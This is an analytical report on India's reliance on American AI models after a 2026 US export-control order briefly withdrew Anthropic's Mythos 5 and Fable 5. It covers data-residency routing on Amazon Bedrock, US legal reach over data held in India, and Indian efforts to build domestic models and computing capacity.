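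Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because Commerce could name everyone who would have it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. An Indian engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but an Indian bank outside the list could not.

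Four days later, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic also promised to give the US government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt notice of serious weaknesses in its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company is not known to have promised India anything similar.

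After a negotiation between Anthropic and the US government, Fable 5 returned with a stricter safety filter, which Anthropic said would block more harmless coding requests than before. The service passes blocked requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the bank in Pune used Fable 5 to check its own code, it would now get the weaker model's answer more often as a result of that negotiation.

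Some Glasswing partners still did not have access to Mythos 5 after the US lifted the control. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve them, but it said it was still coordinating with the US government about them, both in the US and abroad. This may be why, in July, Krishnan of MeitY was still blaming American export restrictions for India's wait.

### What Indian users lost

Indian users lost Fable 5 for 19 days. Nobody has published how many were using it, and most businesses had probably not built anything important on a three-day-old model. Infosys and TCS had been testing their software with Claude Opus 4.7, which the order did not affect.

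The exceptions would have been firms whose software switched automatically to the newest model, a risk Greenberg Traurig singles out. If the bank in Pune had set up its assistant that way, the clerk might have got an error message on Saturday from a tool that had worked on Friday.

The order came a day after TCS announced a partnership with Anthropic that included training 50,000 employees on Claude, according to Business Today's *Indian IT's AI partnerships face first sovereignty scare* (2026). That work could continue on other models. But TCS also planned to build Claude products for banks and public bodies, and it now had to persuade those clients to depend on a supplier that had withdrawn two models overnight.

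Indian banks had a separate reason to be careful with Fable 5. Anthropic requires customer data from the model to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. If Anthropic kept that data abroad, the RBI's 2018 order would bar banks from sending payment records to the model.

### The assurance of 25 June

Less than two weeks after the shutdown, Krishnan raised it with American officials in Washington while attending a summit of Pax Silica. In February, India had joined this US-led initiative to build technology supply chains without China. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reports that on 24 June Krishnan and K Nagraj Naidu of the Ministry of External Affairs met Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative.

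The next day Krishnan told the South China Morning Post that the Americans had said "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off", which he took as an assurance (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’*). Helberg's public statements were weaker. He spoke of a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models and called the talks too sensitive to describe, according to The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout*.

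The assurance has almost no legal force. Neither government appears to have published a text, and an Indian bank cannot go to court over one official's recollection of what another told him. Helberg also works for the State Department, which does not issue these orders. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that an is-informed letter needs no formal sign-off from State. Commerce could therefore send another one even if the officials who reassured India objected. Kessler added that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models.

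The written Pax Silica documents do not guarantee continued access to AI models. The declaration that India signed in February "endeavors" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and officials told PTI that the initiative is not a trade agreement. At the June summit, 35 countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity. *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026) summarises the statement's provisions on investment, data centres and access to computing power, but mentions no commitment to keep a model available.

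The assurance may still have been sincere. Krishnan said the Americans were considering reviewing models before release, and a government that has already vetted a model has less reason to withdraw it later. Under that plan, India would face fewer sudden cut-offs but wait longer for new models. The phrase "once it is provided" is consistent with such a review, but it would also allow Washington to provide nothing. Indian government sources said on 30 June that the US wanted some restrictions in place before wide distribution, according to *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

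Breaking the promise would be politically damaging for the United States, which wants countries like India to build on American AI. Krishnan evidently did not want to rely on that deterrent alone, and told reporters that India needed at least three or four trusted suppliers for a variety of technologies.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The June order is over, but its legal basis still matters to India because a court could block a future order that the law does not allow. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. India is not one of those countries, and Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to base a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. Members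 of Congress also questioned the requirement in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out a more basic objection. Export rules cover sending a controlled item out of the country. They also cover "releasing" technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, because the technology itself stays hidden.

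BIS's earlier advice supports the same conclusion. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided the supplier handed over no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

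Commerce could reply that access may eventually give away some of the technology, because a foreign company can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, that an answer that helps someone build a controlled cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. Rozenshtein considers the order's legal framework at least plausible. Neither argument easily justifies stopping a clerk in Pune from summarising a loan file, though Commerce could say that it had to block everyone because it did not trust the safeguards to block only dangerous requests.

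No court settled the dispute over the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Given BIS's own past advice, the argument against controlling remote use is stronger than the argument for it. But it gives much less protection to a model whose weights are in India. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself, and the Harvard essay likewise says that giving someone access to them is probably a release.

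### Four arrangements under the same order

No published legal analysis appears to examine how the June order applies to servers in India, so this has to be inferred from the order's wording, the general export rules and what Anthropic did.

An Indian bank that stored its data in India but used Fable 5 on servers abroad would have lost the model on 12 June, like everyone else. It would have kept its records and could have sent them to another model, but that would have been true wherever it stored them.

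Indian customers would almost certainly have lost access to Fable 5 even if it had been running on Amazon's servers in Mumbai. Anthropic and Amazon are American companies, and both would have faced American penalties for serving Indian customers without a licence. In June the models also became unavailable on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The order's wording also applies outside the US, since it covers "transfer (in-country)", which means a change of user or use within a single foreign country.

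A lawyer for the Indian bank could reasonably argue against this. If Anthropic had lawfully sent the weights to Mumbai before 12 June, that export would already be complete. Answering a question afterwards does not send anyone the weights, so on BIS's older view Anthropic would need no new licence. The argument might well win in court, but the bank could not make Anthropic act on it, and a company trying to persuade Commerce to lift an order would be very unlikely to risk prosecution to keep one foreign service open.

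Local hosting might even give the US more control over the model. Anthropic would have to send the weights to India, which the Commerce Department could classify as an export much more easily than answers sent from American servers. A narrower order covering only the weights could let Indians use Fable 5 on American servers but forbid Anthropic to install it on Indian ones.

An Indian-run cloud with a working copy would have had a better chance. Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic, so it did not directly bind a company in Hyderabad, which would have been physically able to keep its copy running.

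The operator would still have been under pressure to stop. American technology generally remains subject to US export rules after it leaves the country, and the Commerce Department could have sent the operator a separate notice. Anthropic's contract would probably have required compliance with those rules. Anthropic might also have encrypted the weights and required the server to request a key from California each time it started. A large Indian technology company with American customers would have had a lot to lose by ignoring the US government.

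Only weights already under full Indian control, with no remote lock, would clearly have escaped the switch-off. An Indian organisation would have needed to receive its copy before the order, because from 12 June Anthropic needed a licence to send one. Fable 5 was only three days old at that point.

Before the June order, apparently no general US rule barred sending such weights to India. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put advanced model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Until June, therefore, India lacked Anthropic's weights mostly because Anthropic chose not to provide them.

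Export rules generally exempt open models because they are widely published software. A bank that had already downloaded one could have kept using it throughout June, but the model would probably have been weaker than even Opus 4.8, which remained available to Indian customers. A bank that depended entirely on Anthropic was therefore probably still better equipped during those 19 days than one that had avoided it. An order covering every Claude model would change that, and calls for Indian models after the shutdown were partly about that possibility.

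### Whether Washington was aiming at foreign countries

Some European politicians called the order a "kill switch" against their countries. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, gives the best case against this reading. According to the press reports he cites, the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, and it seemed willing for Americans to lose them too. Officials had no obvious power to stop Americans from using an American model at home. Export control was the strongest tool available at short notice, and it restricts foreigners but not Americans. In the 1990s the United States similarly restricted exports of strong encryption while leaving Americans free to use it.

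Christakis is probably right about the motive, so the episode is poor evidence that Washington wanted to deprive India of AI. He accepts that the dependence is real, because one government's decision was enough to withdraw the models worldwide. For an Indian bank planning for such a withdrawal, the motive matters mainly because it helps the bank estimate how often one might happen and how long it might last.

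American companies also lost Fable 5 in June, which helped foreign users. As Rozenshtein pointed out, the government had reason to fear that a long ban would shake confidence in the US AI industry. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality. If AI companies build such controls, they could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners, and fewer Americans would press for its repeal. A separate service for Indian customers in Mumbai would be especially easy to switch off on its own.

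## Claude and OpenAI models served from Mumbai and Hyderabad

On 5 October 2026 Anthropic began serving Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 from Amazon's data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna had been running in the same two cities since August. An Indian bank can now use a fairly recent American model without sending its customers' files abroad, as long as its software is set to use the right version of the service.

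Both companies sell these models through Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Bedrock lets customers call models from many developers through one interface, and AWS runs the machines.

### How Bedrock routes a request

AWS groups its data centres into Regions, and Mumbai and Hyderabad are separate Regions. The source Region receives a customer's request, and the destination Region, which can be on a different continent, runs the model. The customer controls which Regions may run the model by choosing an inference profile, a label that specifies the model and those Regions.

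In about March 2026, AWS offered Indian customers Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 through a global profile, according to AWS's *Access Anthropic Claude models in India on Amazon Bedrock*. Suppose the bank in Pune used this profile for the clerk's loan summary. The bank's software contacts only Bedrock's address in Mumbai, where it sends the file with a model name that begins with "global". Bedrock then looks for free capacity in any AWS Region except those in China and those reserved for US government work. If it picks Oregon, the encrypted file travels there over Amazon's own network. A machine in Oregon decrypts the file and produces the summary, which returns through Mumbai.

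AWS promoted global routing as a way to handle peaks in demand. It said shopping sites, payment apps and customer service chatbots get three to five times their normal traffic during events such as Diwali, and that a worldwide pool of machines would keep them running.

With India-only routing, the bank's software contacts the same Mumbai address but uses a model name that begins with "in". Bedrock can then send the request only to Mumbai or Hyderabad. AWS's *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock* explains that the file may still travel between the two cities and that Amazon encrypts it on the way. That post covers the OpenAI models, and Business Standard reports that Claude requests are handled the same way.

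AWS still offers global routing from its Indian Regions, so a programmer at a bank who copied the wrong model name from a sample could send loan files abroad without seeing an error message. The bank can prevent this by allowing its software to use a model only through the India profile, and AWS publishes a template for this.

The bank has to allow both cities, though, because a request fails if the bank's internal rules block either of the profile's destinations, even when the other is available, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*. A bank whose auditors had approved only the Mumbai data centres could not use the India profile until they also approved Hyderabad.

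### Where the text and the logs go

AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records which Region processed each request. An auditor can use it to check that the bank's loan files stayed in India, although the evidence comes from the company under audit. The log itself stays in the source Region under both kinds of routing, so a bank could have all its logs in Mumbai even if the model processed every file in Oregon.

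| Data | Global routing from India | India-only routing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer during inference | Any commercial Region | Mumbai or Hyderabad |
| Activity log | Mumbai or Hyderabad | Mumbai or Hyderabad |
| Text that AWS keeps to check for misuse | The Region that processed the request | Mumbai or Hyderabad |

Bedrock does not store prompts or answers by default, but there are exceptions. With GPT-5.6, AWS keeps any text that its automatic filters flag as possible misuse. A loan file would rarely trigger these filters, but a request to find security holes in payment software might.

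The terms for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are stricter. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps every prompt and answer to meet Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, and AWS staff may review them. In June, AWS required Fable 5 customers to agree to share this text with Anthropic, but it now reviews the text itself and does not pass it on. Some large customers can get an exemption. The three Claude models that Anthropic launched in India do not require this review.

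AWS stores text kept for human review in the Region that processed the request. If the bank used Fable 5.2 with global routing, a payment record could be stored in an American data centre for a month, despite the RBI's rule. AWS wrote in a blog post that stored data remains "exclusively within your source Region", which is true of logs but evidently not of text kept for human review.

A bank can set its Bedrock account to retain no data, and Bedrock will then refuse requests to any model that requires retention. The setting applies to one Region at a time, so a bank that uses both Mumbai and Hyderabad has to change it in each. It also stops programmers from storing answers by accident. Under the "default" retention mode, one of Bedrock's interfaces saves each answer so that a conversation can continue later, unless the programmer switches this off.

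AWS limits what its own staff can see of requests it does not retain. Its launch announcement for an earlier Claude model, *Claude Opus 4.7 is now available in Amazon Bedrock*, said that prompts and responses were "never visible to Anthropic or AWS operators". Model developers also have no access to the accounts in which AWS runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. These protections are meaningful, but a bank in Pune has to take them largely on trust. The rules for Fable also changed within months, so a bank would have to keep checking them.

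### How the services arrived

OpenAI's models began running in India 15 months after the company first let customers store data there.

| Date | Step | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI lets customers store data in India | Abroad |
| About March 2026 | AWS offers Claude in India with global routing | Any commercial Region |
| 3 August 2026 | Anthropic announces in-country inference | No change yet |
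| 18 August 2026 | AWS adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna with India-only routing | India |
| 5 October 2026 | Anthropic adds Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 | India |

NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible* reported that Anthropic promised its service "in the coming weeks". The service arrived nine weeks later, after OpenAI's models were already available. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) presented OpenAI's models as suitable for customers whose regulators require in-country inference.

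### The models India did not get

The August launch did not include GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, so Indian customers could use it only through global routing. Neither company explained the omission, according to Mboizi (2026) in *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India*. A larger model generally needs more computing power for each answer, so a shortage of suitable chips in India is a plausible reason, but nobody has confirmed it.

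Anthropic's Indian service was also slightly out of date when it opened. The company had released Claude Opus 5.5 about two weeks earlier and said the model performed about as well as Fable 5.1, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 5.5, Says Delivers Performance Comparable To Fable 5.1* (2026). By early December, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was known to have added a newer model to India-only routing, and no version of Mythos was known to run in India.

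This hardly matters for the clerk's loan summaries, because Opus 5 can summarise a loan file and a bank would gain little from a better model. It matters more for security work, where a slightly stronger model may find a flaw that a weaker one misses. A bank could sensibly send its customers' records to Opus 5 in Mumbai and its source code, stripped of customer data, to a newer model abroad. Data location rules allow this for ordinary banking software.

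Other American companies were taking similar steps. Open noted in August that several big AI companies were competing for Indian business by processing data in the country.

On 2 December, AWS and Anthropic announced an option for AWS to install its own equipment in a customer's data centre and run Claude there. The customer provides the space and power, and AWS operates the machines, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026). Several organisations can share one installation, such as the government agencies in a national AI programme. Amazon named three interested organisations, Akbank, Forlex and Petrobras, none of them Indian.

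Of the public offers so far, this one most resembles the secure facility in India where officials wanted to test Mythos. A ministry could keep its prompts inside a guarded building in Delhi. But AWS would still run the equipment, and Amazon's announcement mentions Claude Opus, not Mythos.

### Prices, capacity and users

OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 per cent and of Terra by 20 per cent on 30 July, less than three weeks before the Indian launch, and AWS passed on the reductions. Amazon recommends Luna for simple, high-volume jobs, such as summarising and sorting documents, and Terra for everyday business work. Luna could probably handle the clerk's loan summaries, and after an 80 per cent cut, the cost per summary is unlikely to decide whether the bank uses a model in India.

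India-only routing may still cost more than global routing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) lists lower prices among the benefits of global routing for OpenAI's models, but AWS's launch posts for India do not quantify the difference.

Capacity is probably a bigger problem than price. AWS has not published how many requests its Indian machines can handle, but a pool of two Regions is much smaller than the worldwide pool it had recommended for Diwali. Claude's India-only service opened about a month before the festival. A bank with strict location rules cannot send its overflow to Singapore, so it needs a fallback, such as a queue for less urgent jobs or a second model. Amazon is adding capacity and plans to invest more than $21 billion in its Indian cloud infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, Mboizi reports.

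Reliance, India's largest private conglomerate, and CRED, a payments app, tested the Claude service before it opened, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic brings in-country Claude inference to India via Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Mahindra's chief technology officer said the service would let the group expand its use of Claude with confidence. NPCI said it was building an AI platform called AiNxt with Claude, but did not say whether it would use India-only routing. None of these companies has published how much it uses the service.

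*Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (Shinde, 2026) reports that Axis Bank, IndusInd Bank and NPCI were already Claude customers in early August. Claude did not run on India-only routing then, so their lawyers had presumably found uses that the rules allowed. This weakens the claim that Indian banks could not use Claude until it ran in India, although these customers may have kept it away from payment records.

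Irina Ghose, who heads Anthropic in India, said software development makes up 45.2 per cent of the work-related tasks that Indians bring to Claude.ai, Anthropic's own app, the Free Press Journal reported. She said this was the highest share in any country. Programmers can often send code abroad legally, so local inference helps least with the work that Indians most often give Claude. It helps most with work that companies had put off. Ghose said it could allow customers to resume projects they had paused while waiting for it.

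### What local inference does for compliance

A bank that uses India-only routing can tell its regulator that the model processes its data in India. For payment records, this removes the doubt over whether holding data for a few seconds in an Oregon data centre counts as storage abroad. Brokers benefit even more because their cloud rules cover processing as well as storage.

The bank still needs a contract that allows audits, a plan for losing the service, and a legal basis for using the customer's data. If a model wrongly described a borrower as bankrupt, the harm would be the same whether it ran in Mumbai or Oregon. Mboizi therefore says local inference can support compliance but does not guarantee it.

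Some coverage of the launch overstated what the law requires. Rediff's *Why Anthropic's Claude AI Is Now Processing Data Within India* (2026) linked the service to local processing norms under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, but the Act has no general requirement to process personal data in India. Anthropic likewise said that many of its most promising public partnerships involve personal data that "cannot leave the country". This may be true for particular contracts or ministries, but not for personal data in general.

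Companies may still be right to prepare for stricter rules. The government can restrict transfers under the Act without going back to Parliament, and moving a system to another country's servers at short notice is expensive. Buying local inference now reduces the risk of having to make such a move.

### What an American order can reach

In 2013, American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails, which it stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the warrant did not extend to Ireland. In March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which extended such warrants to data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control" anywhere in the world.

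An American court can therefore order Amazon to hand over data from its machines in Mumbai, but only data that Amazon still has. If the bank in Pune has set Bedrock to keep nothing, Amazon no longer has the text of last week's loan summaries. An order to Anthropic would produce even less, because Anthropic does not receive the prompts the bank sends through Bedrock. The retention setting protects the bank from such orders more than the location of the servers does.

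However, the RBI advised banks in April to log the prompts and answers of important AI systems, and CERT-In requires organisations to keep system logs for 180 days. Customers can set Bedrock to record the full text of requests and store it on Amazon's servers. A bank that did this to satisfy its Indian regulator would create records that an American court could ask Amazon for.

The bank can reduce this risk by moving the logs to its own machines and deleting Amazon's copy, or by encrypting them with a key only the bank holds. The CLOUD Act does not require a company to decrypt data it has no key for. Neither precaution protects the text during inference.

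The Act also lets providers object to an order that would force them to break another country's law, but only if that country has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act, as Britain and Australia have. India is not known to have signed one. Amazon could still ask a judge to consider Indian law under older legal principles, but the result would be much harder to predict.

American investigators need a legal basis for each demand for an Indian bank's files, and for the contents of recent messages that generally means a warrant from a judge. A prosecutor in New York is unlikely to want the records of a car loan in Pune. Intelligence agencies would be more interested in a list of unfixed security flaws, and they operate under separate laws with far less public scrutiny. The bank should therefore be most careful with security work, even when the model runs in Mumbai.

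American companies also still hold the weights, so another order like the one in June could shut down the Indian service. Customers such as the bank would keep their stored records and logs but lose access to the model.

### Whether the May request caused the launch

Anthropic announced its Indian service 12 weeks after Moneycontrol reported that officials wanted its models hosted in the country. The timing alone does not show that official pressure led to the service. Anthropic attributes it to customer demand, and Ghose said that regulated businesses and government bodies had asked for local processing.

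A company would probably give this explanation whether or not it was the whole truth, since few would publicly admit giving in to a government. The explanation also overlaps with official pressure, because government bodies are among the customers and banks ask for what they expect their regulators to want. If an RBI official's remark made a bank nervous, and the bank then told Anthropic it needed servers in Mumbai, both accounts would be correct.

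In late 2025, before the alarm over Mythos, Anthropic was considering storing data in India and was reportedly exploring a partnership with AWS, whose Hyderabad and Mumbai sites it eventually used. It had commercial reasons to host in the country. India accounted for 7.2 per cent of Claude's worldwide use in September 2025, and use of Anthropic's coding tool there had grown fivefold since June, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office in February 2026.

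OpenAI's models were running in India seven weeks before Claude, although the reports in May described a request to Anthropic and no similar request to OpenAI is known. OpenAI's head of enterprise sales in India also said that local inference mattered to regulated customers. Officials may have spoken to OpenAI privately, but commercial demand explains both launches more simply than a government request does.

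AWS began running Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Seoul, and Sonnet 5 in Singapore, on 29 September, according to *Claude Opus 5 y Sonnet 5 llegan a Seúl y Singapur* (Blanco, 2026), a post on a web-hosting company's blog. The Indian service opened six days later and looks like part of the same regional expansion.

The 2025 report, however, was about storing data, which is a much smaller commitment than running models. When AWS brought Claude to its Indian Regions in March 2026, it offered global routing but no India-only option, so local inference was either not ready or not yet a priority. By August it had become a higher priority, possibly because of the officials' request, new chips, or the need to reassure customers after the June shutdown.

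The request probably did not cause the launch, though it may have led Anthropic to launch earlier or made it more willing to announce a date. An internal plan or an AWS contract from before May would settle the question, but neither company has published one.

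## Models and computing under Indian control

An American order could switch off Claude in Mumbai because American companies hold the model's weights and run the machines. An Indian bank avoids that risk if it runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, on its own computers or an Indian company's. By late 2026 this was realistic for jobs like summarising loan files, but much less so for finding software flaws before attackers do, the job that had alarmed officials that spring.

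The bank in Pune could use Sarvam-105B-1711, which the Bengaluru company Sarvam released on 22 November. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that a compressed version takes up 65 gigabytes and fits on a single Nvidia graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory. The bank could download this version, load it onto a card in its own server room and disconnect the machine from the internet. The clerk's software would send the loan file and receive the summary over the bank's internal network.

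Nobody outside the bank could then read the file or withdraw the model. But the bank would have to do the maintenance that Amazon does for Bedrock customers, and buy more cards if many clerks used the assistant at once. It could instead pay an Indian company to run the model.

### What Sarvam has built

Sarvam trained its original 105-billion-parameter model and a smaller 30-billion-parameter one from scratch. It did so entirely in India, on computers provided under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. Business Today's *The Sarvam moment* (2026) reports that the core group had about 15 people. They used 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips from the Indian data-centre company Yotta.

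The computing was cheap by the standards of leading AI companies. Sarvam received a subsidy of ₹987 million for six months' use of the chips, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. The mission covers 40 per cent of such bills, which implies a total of about ₹2.5 billion, or $26 million. Suppliers offered H100s at around ₹140 an hour, which gives almost the same total.

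Kanchwala reports that the November version averages 73.9 across eight benchmarks for conversational agents. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scores 74.0 on the same tests, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scores 66.3. Sarvam charges ₹25 per million output tokens, which is $0.26 at about 97 rupees to the dollar. Gemini, at $0.85, is about three times as expensive. A comparison posted on X converted Sarvam's price to $0.15, which would make Gemini more than five times as expensive.

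Both rivals are cheap, lightweight models, and Sarvam puts its own model in the same class. Sarvam has caught up with the American companies' lowest-tier models, which is enough for much of a bank's routine paperwork.

Indian developers may have an advantage in speech. According to PIB, the government's press office, Sarvam's transcription model covers all 22 languages listed in India's constitution and can handle telephone-quality sound and speakers who mix languages. A bank whose customers phone in Marathi might value that more than better performance in advanced mathematics.

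Sarvam is also planning a model with more than a trillion parameters and intends to charge a fifth of what global rivals do, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. The government is supporting the work. Sarvam is not known to have released any part of the model, and size alone would not make it as capable as the best American models.

### Chips without enough users

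The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.1 billion) over five years. More than 40 per cent of that goes to subsidised computing, according to an analysis cited in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). The mission has brought in about 38,000 chips, which startups and researchers can rent for around ₹65 an hour. Private companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, buy and run the chips.

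Many of these chips appear to be idle. A senior official said in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), so the government was likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. It plans to add 10,000 chips, and this time it will buy five years of use in advance and pass the hours on to applicants.

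By the summer the mission had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would keep the pool's 38,000 chips busy for about ten days. The total apparently excludes the largest users, since Sarvam's six-month allocation alone comes to nearly 18 million chip-hours. Together, the two would keep all the chips busy for about a month, though other model builders also had allocations.

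Yet Indian investors also complain of a shortage of computing power. Both complaints can be true, because training a leading model takes a very large number of chips wired together in one place, and the mission's chips are divided among many suppliers. The chips are also ageing. Of the 18,693 in the first round of bidding, 12,896 were H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

The idle chips may give the government another reason to favour local hosting. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven*, a study of India's data-centre boom, describes the country's data localisation measures as partly a way to raise domestic demand for computing. The officials quoted in May did not mention this motive.

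### C-DAC, Yotta and the announced projects

Sarvam has signed an agreement with the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), the state body behind India's PARAM supercomputers, to run its models on C-DAC's Rudra servers. In Sarvam AI's announcement, *Sarvam and C-DAC come together to build India’s sovereign AI stack*, the partners promise a system "built, owned and operated in India, from silicon to application". The announcement presents the deployments as plans and gives no sizes or test results. In October, Business Standard still described the partners as "working towards" the system.

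C-DAC designs the Rudra servers and Indian firms assemble them, but the processors come from foreign companies like Intel, AMD and Nvidia, according to a government answer to the Parliament of India. The servers would still be useful to a ministry, because a state body could run both the machines and the model without sending anything to a foreign operator.

Yotta's platform with IBM is further along. The companies announced it on 7 May, about a day before reports of the hosting request to Anthropic appeared, and it had launched by October. It combines Yotta's Shakti Cloud with IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, software for building AI agents, and is intended for businesses and government bodies, according to Rediff's *IBM, Yotta Join Forces To Offer AI Platform In India* (2026). Neither its capacity nor any test results are publicly known.

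An Indian company runs this cloud, so it meets one version of what officials wanted in May. But IBM is American, and the US government could order it to stop supplying updates or support. On 31 July, IBM also announced a collaboration with Sarvam, aimed at government and regulated firms, which it calls "full-stack AI sovereignty" (IBM, 2026).

| Project | Running by early December 2026 | Announced |
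|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI computing | About 38,000 chips | 10,000 more chips; a system rated at 1.1 billion billion calculations a second |
| Sarvam | Models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters; a hosting service called Token Factory | A model with more than a trillion parameters |
| Sarvam and C-DAC | No deployment reported | Sarvam's models on Rudra servers |
| Yotta and IBM | A platform for AI agents | No expansion reported |
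| BharatGen and L&T | BharatGen's multilingual models | AI chips designed in India |

BharatGen, a government-funded group of universities and institutes, received ₹9.89 billion from the mission, ten times Sarvam's computing subsidy. It signed an agreement with the engineering group L&T in April, according to w.media's *BharatGen and L&T sign MoU to build India’s Sovereign AI compute platform* (2026).

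### The government's plans after June

Within three days of the American order that cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Indian government had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. Kumar, relaying an Economic Times report in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, writes that the government would use the findings to expand the IndiaAI Mission or start a new programme. The next phase would include more data centres in India so that processing stayed in the country. NITI Aayog is not known to have published its recommendations.

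In July the IT minister promised more computing capacity (Times of Oman, *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*, 2026). The cabinet also approved ₹1.27 trillion for the semiconductor industry (Business Today, *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026). That is twelve times the IndiaAI Mission's budget, though the money is for chips in general.

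In November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask defence, aerospace and other critical sectors to prefer Indian models and avoid leading foreign ones. This is the closest thing to a rule about models so far, though it is still only a possibility. Such a request would go further than the one made to Anthropic in May, because moving a foreign model to an Indian server would not satisfy it.

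### Whether to spend ₹500 billion a year

Mohandas Pai, an investor and former finance chief of Infosys, wants the government to create a sovereign AI fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year. He also proposed a ₹2 trillion credit guarantee for cloud infrastructure, hardware and chips. The fund would spend about 24 times as much per year as the IndiaAI Mission does on average. The Next Web calculated that the fund would quadruple annual spending, but it seems to have compared one year of the fund with the mission's whole multi-year budget.

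The best reason to pay for an Indian frontier model, one that competes with the world's strongest, is that downloaded models go out of date. If a foreign developer stopped giving away new versions, a bank checking its code with an old copy would fall further behind whenever attackers got a better model. Only a country that can train strong models can be sure of getting the next one. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, made a broader case, warning that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026).

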